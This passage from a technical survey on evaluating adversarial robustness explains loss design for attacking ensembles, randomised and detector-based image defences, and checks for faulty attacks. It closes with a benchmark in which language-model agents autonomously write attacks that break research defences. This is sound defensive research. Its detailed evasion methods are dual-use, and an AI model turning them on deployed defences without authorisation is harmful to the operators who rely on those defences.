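They also compared the complete method, including the capped loss, with the standard one of the time, which computes a separate minimum-distortion attack for each image in turn and adds the results to δ. Both methods used the same 5,000 training images, ten passes over them and a budget of 10 brightness levels. On new images, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% with the older method and to 22.5% with the complete method, which took about a sixth of the time. Much of that gain presumably comes from the optimiser, since in a separate CIFAR-10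 test using the same loss, accuracy was 42.56% with plain gradient steps and 13.79% with signed steps.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) limits each image's influence by clamping the logit values in its loss, and reports that this loss fooled the classifier more often than cross-entropy did.

Even with a suitable loss, the tester has to choose the right measure of attack success. Earlier work on universal perturbations often reported the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes. Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy instead, because the fooling ratio also rises when a perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

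## Voting and randomised models: when the average loss and success disagree

Against a defence that combines several models, one perturbation may have to fool many models on the same image. How many depends on whether the defence averages the models' probabilities, takes a majority vote, or draws one model at random for each query. Attackers often use a loss that averages over the models in all three cases, but it matches success only when the defence averages in the same way.

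### Two votes against a higher average

Suppose three models vote between the true class and one wrong class, the target. The table compares two altered inputs.

| Target's probability in each model | Average | Votes for the target | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.37 | 2 | yes |
| 0.99, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.63 | 1 | no |

An attack that maximises the average picks the second input, which fails. Maximising cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities also picks the second input, since the loss is 0.47 for the success and 0.99 for the failure. The first input's average is lowered by a model whose vote the attack doesn't need, and the second's is raised by confidence that doesn't make a vote count for more.

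With three models and two classes, the target class can win the majority vote with an average probability just above 1/3 and lose it with an average just below 2/3. As the number of models grows, the range of averages where either outcome is possible widens towards 1/4 to 3/4.

Averaging the log-probability margins also scores the failure above the success. The margins are −3.89, +0.20 and +0.20 for the success, which average −1.16, and +4.60, −0.20 and −0.20 for the failure, which average +1.40. Clipping positive margins to zero removes the credit for +4.60, but the success still scores lower because of its −3.89.

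The second-highest of the three margins is a consistent loss for this vote. It is positive exactly when at least two models choose the target. Here it is +0.20 for the success and −0.20 for the failure. With more than two classes, the attack needs a separate run for each target, using the target's lead over every other class. The drawback is that the gradient comes from only one model at a time and changes abruptly when the ranking of the models changes.

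If the defence itself averages the probabilities, a loss on that average is the right choice. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked averages the probabilities of models trained to disagree about the wrong classes. The original evaluation reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 because its attack stopped too early, after ten gradient steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. More restarts and a second type of attack brought it to 0%.

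### EMPIR: an inconsistent loss that was good enough

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) proposed a voting defence whose models differ in numerical precision. Networks that store their weights and activations in a few bits tend to resist attacks better than ordinary 32-bit networks, but they classify clean images less accurately. The CIFAR-10 defence combines one ordinary network with two low-precision ones and outputs the majority vote.

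Sen and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradients of the models that voted for its current answer. With 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, the defence's accuracy was 13.55%, compared with 10.69% for the ordinary network alone.

These figures suggest the attack was weak. The budget is more than three times the standard 8/255, at which PGD should already bring an undefended network close to 0% accuracy. In another of their tests, a one-step gradient attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 20.45%, while a 40-step attack starting from the unaltered image reduced it only to 24.59%. More steps should reduce accuracy further, so a result like this often means that the gradients are misleading or the attack has a fault.

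Tramèr and colleagues started with the simplest loss they could think of, cross-entropy on the average of the three models' probabilities. They knew it was inconsistent, because two models can win the vote even if the third gives the wrong class no probability, but they tested it before working on a better one. With this loss, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, less than a third of the original budget. They concluded that their recommendations, including the one about consistent losses, are "not hard-and-fast rules".

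The loss probably worked because the attack could push it well past the ambiguous range. With ten classes, a model votes for the true class only if it gives that class a probability of at least 0.1. If two of the three models vote for the true class, its average probability is at least 0.067, so the cross-entropy of that average is at most 2.71. If the loss is higher, the true class has at most one vote. An attack on three weak models can easily push the loss above 2.71, especially because a perturbation that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data.

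The 1.5% is a valid upper limit on robust accuracy whatever the loss, because the real vote determined whether each attack succeeded. If accuracy had stayed at 40%, however, we could not have told whether the defence was strong or the loss had led the attack to the wrong inputs. An inconsistent loss is therefore reasonable to try first, but a failed attack with it is not evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise to find out whether a consistent loss would reduce this defence's accuracy to 0%.

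### A model drawn at random

A randomised ensemble chooses model i with probability α_i each time it receives an input, and the attacker can't influence the draw. Success is then a matter of degree. For a perturbation δ, the expected accuracy on one image is

A(δ) = Σ_i α_i · [1 if model i classifies x + δ correctly, 0 if not]

The attacker tries to minimise A(δ). *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warned that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. Dbouk and Shanbhag gave a formal result on this problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022).

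They call a perturbation adversarial if it lowers the expected accuracy at all. They call an attack consistent if it always finds an adversarial perturbation within the budget when one exists and every model classifies the original image correctly. This definition applies to the whole attack algorithm, not just its loss. It requires only that the attack fool at least one model, not that it find the lowest possible A(δ).

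The usual attack is PGD on the expected loss, Σ_i α_i · L_i(x + δ), where L_i is the cross-entropy of model i. Dbouk and Shanbhag analysed it for linear classifiers with two classes, where model i has the weight vector w_i and the label y is +1 or −1. The gradient of the expected loss is

g = −y · Σ_i α_i λ_i w_i

where each λ_i lies between 0 and 1. This is also the direction in which PGD would attack a single linear classifier with weights Σ_i α_i λ_i w_i. Each step therefore targets a blend of the models, which may not resemble any model that the defence can draw.

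For example, suppose an attack can move an input in a plane by a distance of at most 1. Model 1 errs if the input moves more than 0.9 to the right, model 2 errs if it moves more than 0.9 upwards, and the defence picks each model half the time. Moving the input 1 to the right fools model 1 and lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. PGD on the expected loss moves it diagonally, 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, and fools neither model. If the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit equals the distance past each model's boundary, the average cross-entropy is 0.60 for the diagonal move and 0.54 for the move to the right. The diagonal move maximises the expected loss, so a better optimiser would not help.

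The terms can also cancel, leaving no gradient, if the models' weight vectors point in opposite directions. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a defender can exploit both effects by training the models to have dissimilar gradients. The ensemble then looks more robust under this attack but may not be.

A footnote in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) recommends averaging the models' logits instead of their losses. This doesn't remove the problem, because the gradient is still a positive combination of the individual models' gradients.

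### Attacking one model at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack is called ARC, for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". For linear classifiers with two classes, it goes through the models once, starting with the one that the defence is most likely to draw:

1. Compute the distance from the original image to the model's decision boundary, and the direction that reaches it soonest.
2. Add a multiple of that direction to the current perturbation and rescale the result to length ε. If the boundary is closer than ε, choose the multiple large enough that the result is sure to fool this model.
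3. Compute the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble on the new input, and keep the new perturbation if the accuracy has not risen.

In the example, the candidate for model 1 moves the input 1 to the right. ARC keeps it because it lowers the expected accuracy from 100% to 50%. The candidate for model 2 fools that model but no longer fools model 1, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%. No allowed perturbation does better, since fooling both models would require moving the input at least 1.27.

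ARC is consistent for these classifiers because, if any model's boundary lies within the budget, the candidate for that model fools it. The expected accuracy then falls below 100%, and ARC never accepts a perturbation that raises it again. But *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that finding the best perturbation is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

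For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure over many small steps. At each step it treats every model as linear near the current input and moves the input toward the nearest boundary with another class, using a distance estimate much like the one in MALT. The proof doesn't cover this version. When there are many classes, computing the distance to each one is slow, but restricting the search to four classes made the evaluation more than 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without reducing its accuracy.

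### What ARC found

The defence from *Randomization matters* uses two models. The first is trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the second is trained on adversarial examples made against the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag built such pairs with five network designs and chose the probabilities of drawing each model that gave the best result under expected-loss PGD. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 8/255.

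| Network | First model alone, PGD | Random pair, expected-loss PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Every pair looks 9 to 15 points more robust than its first model alone under expected-loss PGD, but is 3 to 6 points less robust under ARC. These columns compare different attacks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also used ARC while varying the probability of drawing each model, and the pair did best when the defence always drew the first model.

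Under expected-loss PGD, the best probability of choosing the first model was about 0.9. If an attack always fooled the second model and did as well as PGD on the first, the ResNet-20 pair would have a robust accuracy of 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, which is close to the 40.71% under ARC. So the second model probably adds almost no robustness and replaces a better model a tenth of the time. Expected-loss PGD may have used much of its perturbation budget on the second model, because an unbounded loss can contribute a large share of the total even with a weight of 0.1.

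Restarts gave direct evidence that the expected loss was at fault. On the ResNet-20 pair, accuracy rose from 62.80% with one random start to 62.95% with ten, and under ℓ2 it rose from 69.28% to 70.14%. Keeping the best of ten starts can only raise the expected loss, yet the attack became weaker. The differences are small, but a stronger search with a consistent loss should never weaken the attack.

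The gap between the attacks was larger for three networks trained with DVERGE, which gives each model different weaknesses. Each model was about 87% accurate on perturbations made against the others, but perturbations made against the model itself defeated it completely. When each model was equally likely to be chosen, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under expected-loss PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

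### Where ARC misses

ARC treats the models separately, so it can miss a perturbation that fools several together. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) showed this with two linear classifiers. The same happens in the earlier example if each model errs after a move of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The diagonal move then fools both models, but ARC first moves right and then mostly upwards, fooling only one at a time.

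| Distance at which each model errs | Expected accuracy, expected-loss PGD | Expected accuracy, ARC | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the angle between their two classifiers from 0 to 180 degrees and found that neither following the combined gradient nor attacking one model at a time was always better. When the models have similar weaknesses, the combined gradient tends to point to an input that fools both. When their weaknesses differ, the combined gradient can point to an input that fools neither, so attacking one model at a time is more reliable.

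Their own attack, the lattice climber, tries to move from one set of models that a single perturbation can fool together to a larger such set. They prove guarantees for binary linear classifiers and report that, on synthetic and real datasets, the attack fools several models at once better than existing attacks do. A tester can also run ARC and expected-loss PGD on each image, compute the exact expected accuracy under each perturbation by running every model, and keep the perturbation that gives the lower accuracy.

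### Rescaling the scores

A defence can also add randomness after the model has computed its logits. Some attackers can't access a model's weights and see only the scores it returns. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, makes random changes to the image and keeps a change if the scores show progress. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposed a defence against such attacks. For each query, the defence draws a positive number m at random from a range such as 0.5 to 10 and multiplies every logit by m.

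Multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the classes, so the defence loses no accuracy. It also preserves the sign of the margin, so an attacker can still recognise every success, and every success still has a higher margin than any failure. But the defence disturbs comparisons between failures, which the attack relies on to make progress.

Suppose the current image has a margin of −2 and a change improves it to −1. If the defence draws the multiplier m = 1 for the first query and m = 8 for the second, the attacker sees −2 and −8 and rejects the change. A change that worsens the margin to −3 appears as −1.8 if m = 0.6, so the attacker accepts it. The loss is consistent on each query but very hard to maximise.

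On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack succeeded on every image at ε = 0.05, using 115 queries on average. When m ranged from 0.5 to 10, it succeeded on 59.85% of images within 10,000 queries, and when m ranged up to 1,000, it succeeded on 43.05%.

The distortion makes the scores less reliable for honest users who depend on them. The network's average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

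### How much averaging restores

As with other randomised defences, an attacker can query the same image k times and average the results. For m between 0.5 and 10, the margin's relative error is about 52% with one query, 17% with ten and 5% with a hundred. Small improvements are hard to detect even with a hundred queries. If a change improves the margin from −2 to −1.9, comparing one query on each image gives the right order about 53% of the time, and comparing averages of a hundred gives it about three quarters of the time.

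The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded with averaging. The first three rows come from 2,000 images and at most 1,000 attack steps, and the others from 1,000 images.

| Queries averaged per step | Success, m from 0.5 to 10 | Success, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% |
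| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% |

Averaging a hundred queries therefore restores much, but not all, of the attack's success. Successful attacks then took 2,000 to 2,200 queries on average, nearly twenty times as many as without the defence. A limit of 10,000 queries also leaves the attack only 100 steps, which may explain why the results level off. (The paper gives 500 steps, which doesn't fit its own numbers.) Against another defence, which adds slight random noise to the input, success fell from 97% to 84% as the number of averaged queries rose from 25 to 100.

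Dashtbani and colleagues argue that a wider range for m forces the attacker to average more queries. The results with up to ten queries support this, but the results with 50 or 100 show almost no difference. For margins computed from logits, the wider range should matter little, because it raises the relative error of a single query only from 52% to 58%. It has a larger effect on probabilities, because a large m pushes them so close to 0 or 1 that changes in the margin barely affect them.

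A loss that doesn't depend on scale might make averaging unnecessary. The DLR loss is a ratio of two logit differences, so the scaling factor m cancels out when the attacker receives the scaled logits, as in the paper's threat model. Dashtbani and colleagues used averaging as their adaptive attack on this defence, so how well Square Attack would do with DLR remains to be tested.

If the service returns probabilities instead, their logarithms give the same ratios, unless a probability has rounded to zero. With a logit gap of 5 and m = 500, the smaller probability would be e^(−2500) times the larger, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. An attacker who receives a zero could discard the query and try again until the defence draws a smaller m, or use an attack that needs only the predicted class. Random scaling does not affect these label-only attacks, but they usually take thousands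 of queries.

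## Building and testing a loss from the condition for success

Several of the losses above rewarded changes that the defence never checks, or left out a condition that it does check. A tester can avoid both mistakes by writing down the exact condition for success and building the loss from it:

1. Write success as a set of simple conditions connected by "and" and "or".
2. Give each condition a margin, a number that is positive when the condition holds and negative when it does not.
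3. Replace every "and" with the minimum of the margins and every "or" with the maximum. For "not", change the sign.

Suppose each condition has a number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. The minimum of these numbers is then positive exactly when every condition holds, and the maximum is positive exactly when at least one does. The same reasoning applies when a minimum or maximum becomes part of a longer formula, so the complete loss is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

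Every success then has a higher loss than every failure, so the loss is consistent for the same reason the untargeted margin is. A loss of exactly zero is a tie, which satisfies some success conditions but not others.

A plain classifier errs if the first wrong class scores higher than the true class, or the second does, and so on. The recipe turns this condition into the maximum of z_i − z_y over the wrong classes, which is the untargeted margin.

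### The formula for a classifier with detectors

An attack on the integrated classifier succeeds if, for some wrong class t, the base classifier outputs t and detector t's score is at least τ. The margin for the first condition is M_t, class t's lead over all the other classes, and the margin for the second is h_t − τ. "For some t" is a long "or", so the loss is

L = max_(t≠y) min( M_t, h_t − τ )

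In the earlier case, the base classifier outputs class 1, detector 1 scores −2, detector 2 scores 1.5 and the threshold is 0. If the logits are (1, 2, −1), with the true class first, then M_1 = 1 and M_2 = −3. The table compares this loss with the defenders' loss, which is the highest wrong-class detector score.

| Situation | Defenders' loss | New loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | −2 | rejected |
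| Detector 2 rises to 2.5 | 2.5 | −2 | rejected |
| Detector 1 rises to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | error accepted |

The new loss is unaffected by the useless change and rises with the useful one. It always equals the smaller margin for the best class, so it avoids the sudden drop in the two-part loss that Tramèr and colleagues used.

As with the untargeted margin, an attack can replace the outer maximum with one run per wrong class t, each maximising min(M_t, h_t − τ). It can't split the minimum into separate runs, because one perturbation may fool the classifier and another the detector even when no allowed perturbation fools both.

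For the generative classifier, some wrong class's detector has to score higher than the true class's detector and at least τ:

L = max_(t≠y) min( h_t − h_y, h_t − τ ) = max_(t≠y) h_t − max( h_y, τ )

The attack still succeeds here if another wrong class outscores the target, because the defence outputs that class and accepts it. With τ = 0, the loss is +0.5 for the scores (0.5, 1, 0). It is −2 for both (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2), so raising all the scores together no longer increases the loss.

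The recipe also gives the loss for a majority vote of three models. The attack succeeds if models 1 and 2 choose the target, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Taking the smaller margin in each pair, and then the largest of those three values, gives the second-highest margin, which is the consistent loss given earlier.

A tester doesn't always need the full formula. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with an attack close to plain gradient ascent and adding a term only when the simpler attack fails, because simple attacks are easier to debug. The loss can also leave out a component that rarely stops an attack, as long as the final check includes it.

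### Conditions that are hard to turn into margins

Some conditions, such as the boundary check that counts attack steps, have no margin with a useful gradient. A common workaround is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the output with the real component and the gradient with a smooth substitute. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA suits only components that are already almost differentiable. For the boundary check, they used a search that didn't need the check's gradient.

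If the defence is random, the margin from a single draw is unreliable. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, randomly discards a large share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The original attack used BPDA with only one random draw per step. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 35% for a model with ordinary training and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws at each step, which reduced accuracy further, to 15% and 32%.

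Averaging helps an attack when it is done within each step, because it gives a steadier gradient. Mixup Inference, also one of the thirteen, blends the input with 15 images from other classes and averages the logits of the blends. Its inventors ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. Averaging perturbations from several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack and drew new images at every step, which cut accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

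For other systems, the condition for success is hard even to state. For language models, for example, the likelihood of a fixed reply is an imperfect proxy for harmful behaviour.

### The same construction in control engineering

Control engineers used minimums and maximums this way about a decade before the 2020 principle. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, wanted to measure how firmly a signal meets a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One of their examples is "if the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". They show two signals that both meet this requirement, but one violates it after a little noise is added.

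They first give each simple condition a signed distance, which is positive when the signal's value lies inside the set that satisfies the condition and negative when it lies outside. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, and "not" a change of sign. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, and "eventually" a maximum over time.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive result means the signal meets the requirement and a negative one means it doesn't. A result of zero is inconclusive, because a point on the edge of a set has distance zero whether or not the edge belongs to the set.

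Engineers use the resulting number to look for faults. An optimiser changes the inputs to a simulated system and tries to push the number below zero. An attack on a classifier does the same with the requirement "the defence answers correctly or rejects the image". The attack loss is the negative of that requirement's number.

The translation from formula to number is mechanical. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, describes an algorithm that does this for one such logic, signal temporal logic, in time proportional to the size of the signal.

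Fainekos and Pappas also prove that if the number is ε, every signal that stays closer than |ε| to the original at all times gets the same answer. This estimate can be too cautious. For a signal fixed at 0 and the requirement "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1", the formula gives 1, although the signal could move by almost 2 without violating the requirement.

Attack losses lack this second guarantee, because logits and detector scores aren't distances between images. Only the sign of the loss has a fixed meaning, so an image with a loss of −0.1 may need a larger change for the attack to succeed than one with a loss of −5.

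### Margins on different scales

Multiplying a margin by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so the minimum stays consistent whatever units its terms use. A sum doesn't have this property. In the earlier example in a plane, the attack can move the input by up to 1.5. Let r be the distance the input moves right and s the distance it moves up, and suppose the classifier's margin is 3(r − 1) and the detector's is s − 1.

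| Loss | Best point within the budget | Classifier's margin | Detector's margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the margins | r = 1.42, s = 0.47 | +1.27 | −0.53 | failure |
| Minimum of the margins | r = 1.03, s = 1.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | success |

An attack that maximizes the sum moves mostly to the right because a step in that direction raises the sum three times as fast. The sum is 0.74 there, but only 0.24 after the diagonal move that fools both.

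Scale still affects which condition an attack works on when its loss is the minimum of two margins. If only one condition fails, only its margin is negative, so the attack works on that condition whatever the units. If both fail, the attack works on the one with the more negative margin. For example, if the lead is −20 logits and the detector's margin is a probability that never falls below −0.5, the attack works only on the classifier at least until the lead rises above −0.5. A tester who wants a more even start can divide each margin by its typical size on clean images.

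Dividing a margin by the length of its gradient gives a rough distance to the boundary, which MALT uses to choose target classes. The attack should treat the divisor as a constant when it takes a step. Otherwise it can raise the loss by lengthening the gradient, without getting closer to success. For example, a margin of −3 with a gradient of length 2 gives a loss of −1.5. If the attack moves to a point where the margin is still −3 but the gradient has length 6, the loss rises to −0.5.

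### A gradient from one term at a time

The gradient of the minimum comes from a single condition. With two conditions, the attack alternates between them, although a step on one may undo progress on the other. Orthogonal steps address this problem. With hundreds of conditions, the attack becomes very slow. For example, DeepSpeech divides ten seconds of sound into 500 frames, so 1,000 steps on the minimum would average two steps per frame.

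For a long list of conditions that must all hold, a sum of clipped margins works better:

L = −Σ_j c_j · max( −m_j, 0 )

Here m_j is the margin of condition j and c_j is a positive weight. Apart from ties, the loss is zero when every condition holds and negative when any of them fails, so if success is possible, any input that maximizes the loss succeeds. Only the unmet conditions contribute to the gradient, as in Carlini and Wagner's second loss for speech, which has this form. The weights don't affect which inputs count as successes, but they affect the attack's path and where it can get stuck.

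Some researchers who search for faults in control systems have similarly replaced the minimum with a sum or an average, so that more of the terms influence the search. These variants suit some requirements better than others, and a plain average can lose the guarantee about the sign, as the sum did in the plane.

### Smoothing can change the sign

Another way to get a gradient from every term is to smooth the maximum or the minimum. Applied to margins m_1 to m_n, the smooth maximum from earlier is

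(1/μ) · log Σ_j e^(μ·m_j)

Suppose success requires at least one of two conditions to hold, and both have margins of −0.3. The attack has failed, and the true maximum is −0.3. With μ = 1, the smooth maximum is −0.3 + log 2 ≈ +0.39, which wrongly indicates success.

With nine wrong classes and μ = 1, the error can reach log 9, or 2.20, so an attack that is two logits short for every class could have a positive loss. With two terms and μ = 10, the error is at most 0.07, and the example gives −0.23, which has the right sign. But a large μ brings back the original problem, since almost all of the gradient then comes from one term.

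The smooth minimum, −(1/μ) · log Σ_j e^(−μ·m_j), errs in the other direction. With μ = 1, two conditions that both hold with margins of +0.3 give −0.39, so a success looks like a failure.

Subtracting the largest possible error, (log n)/μ, from the smooth maximum guarantees that no failure scores above zero, but it can make a success score below zero. With μ = 1, for example, margins of +0.3 and −5 are a success but score −0.39.

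Using the smooth version only for the gradient and the exact formula to compare inputs is safer. Croce and colleagues similarly separated the two for masked cross-entropy. The steps still follow the smooth loss, so the attack should raise μ during the run or finish with some steps on the exact formula.

### Testing whether the loss tracks success

Even a correct formula can be coded wrongly, and many attacks use a loss that nobody derived from the condition for success. A direct test is to run the complete defence on altered images from several attacks, including images from intermediate steps. If a failed image has a higher loss than a successful one, the pair violates the second demand on a loss, that every success outscores every failure. Comparing the two images also shows what the loss rewards by mistake.

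The test requires some successful attacks, and the tester can raise the budget to get them because the condition for success doesn't depend on the budget. If the loss targets one class t, the tester should count only attacks that make the model predict t, because an attack can succeed with another class while the loss for t is still negative.

A second test is to remove the perturbation budget. The attack can then turn the image into any other image, including a clean one from another class, so its success rate "should always be 100%", as Tramèr and colleagues write. The defenders' loss for the generative classifier can fail this test.

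However, a loss that merely wastes perturbation can pass the unlimited run, because there is no budget for the waste to use up. That run shows whether the attack can succeed at all, and the ranking test is better at exposing a loss that uses a limited budget badly.

Comparing attacks can reveal problems at the real budget. If one targeted run per class finds errors that an untargeted run with the same number of steps misses, the untargeted attack has a weakness in its loss or its search. An attack designed for a defence should also do clearly better than one that ignores it. The Mixup Inference paper reported similar results for both kinds of attack on an adversarially trained model, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a warning sign. The two attacks designed specifically for ME-Net in its original paper did much worse than PGD with BPDA.

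Comparing the defence with its parts can also help. ME-Net with adversarial training had 32% accuracy against the stronger attack, but the same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the attack used during training was too weak, so the network never learned to resist the worst perturbations.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 set of guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and others, is the standard source for checks of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues cite it for the check that more steps and restarts should hardly change the result. That check shows whether the search has converged, but an attack can converge on the maximum of the wrong loss.

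### Six automatic warning signs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the guidelines did not prevent the thirteen faulty evaluations. They argue that testers neglected the advice because it is hard to apply, and propose six indicators that a program can compute.

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
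| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The last step fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best step |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model that the attack used, but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the loss |
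| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails without a budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences, most of which were known to have faulty evaluations. They used the warnings to fix the attacks and also ran APGD with two standard losses. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence, so one percentage point is one image.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Attack after the fixes |
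|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse models | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of Yu and colleagues' detectors | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither standard loss is reliable across the table. Cross-entropy gets nowhere against defensive distillation, where its gradient vanishes. DLR is much weaker than cross-entropy against two of the defences that can reject an image. (For JPEG compression, all the attacks in the table except the last ran on the undefended model, so those figures reflect poor transfer as well as the loss.)

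Deep neural rejection adds an extra class that means "reject". An untargeted attack can get trapped in the reject class, because an ordinary margin treats it as one more wrong answer. The recipe from the start of this section avoids this. The attack succeeds when an ordinary wrong class scores higher than both the true class and the reject class, so the loss is the highest ordinary wrong-class score minus the larger of the true-class and reject-class scores. Pintor and colleagues fixed their attack in a related way, by steering it away from the reject class, and also ran more steps.

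DLR has a different problem with this defence. Far from the training data, all the scores become nearly equal. DLR's denominator then gets very small, and the loss saturates.

After the fixes, the attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two warnings, one for incomplete optimisation and one for failing even with no limit on the perturbation. These warnings appear justified, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the same defence's accuracy to nearly 0%.

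Two sound evaluations, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, produced no warnings. But when Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six newer robust models, the attack failed even with an unlimited perturbation budget on at least two of the ten images they tried for each model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The warning shows that APGD can get stuck before reaching errors that certainly exist, but not that it missed any within 8/255, so the published accuracies may still be close to the truth.

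None of the six indicators directly tests whether a failed attack can score higher than a successful one. A loss that includes every component but raises the wrong detector's score could pass them all, so the ranking test is still worth running. Pintor and colleagues caution that the absence of warnings doesn't prove that a stronger attack would fail.

### Whether a program can design the attack

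Four of the fixes in the table of indicators are fairly mechanical, but Pintor and colleagues say the other two, which change the loss, are not easy to automate. Tramèr and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2020, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They had some evidence from AutoAttack, whose creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defences they studied. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it can't run directly on many of the others, such as those with detectors.

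They also argued, in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. This rules out a single fixed attack that works on every defence. The argument is less convincing against a program that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it, since people work that way too.

An intermediate approach is to let a program choose among known techniques. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao and colleagues sorted the components of existing adaptive attacks into three groups and built a tool that searches for a good combination of them, including the loss. On ten of the 24 defences they tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Pintor and colleagues note that the tool needs much more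 computation.

Yao and colleagues agreed that inventing a truly new attack was beyond automation at the time. Their tool can pick the right loss only if that loss is in its search space. A tool could widen that space by translating a written condition for success into minimums and maximums, as the software for temporal logic does. Someone would still have to read the defence, state the condition correctly and find margins with useful gradients.

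Language models can now attempt this part as well. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on such models can break image defences without human help. An agent receives the defence's code and a description of it, usually the original paper, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. Running the defence on those images shows whether the attack worked.

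The benchmark contains 24 simplified defences from a course for people learning to evaluate robustness and 51 implementations from real research code. In the preprint of the same study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report narrowing more than 600,000 papers to 211 diverse defences with public code. Most of these still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 46 papers.

| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
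|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The best single agent in the March 2025 preprint broke 21% of the real defences, so the scores rose considerably within months. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The two columns suggest that much of the difficulty lies in working with untidy code. The course defences implement real ideas from the literature, but in a form that is easy to analyse. The preprint also reports that giving an agent the paper with a published attack did not significantly raise its success rate, so for those models, at least, knowing how to break a defence was not the main obstacle.

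A high score would not prove that agents can design good losses, because some of the defences already had published attacks, which may have been in the models' training data, and attacks that don't use gradients can break many of the defences. According to the preprint, a success on the benchmark also doesn't show whether the original defence works, because some implementations are simplified or may use poor settings.

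These results count against the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since agents have broken more than a third of the real defences without a person designing the attack. They are consistent with the narrower claim that no tool can evaluate every defence comprehensively. Anyone can confirm that an agent has broken a defence by running the defence on the agent's images. But if the agent fails, the tester still has to find out whether the defence is strong or the agent chose a poor loss, just as with an attack that a person designed.
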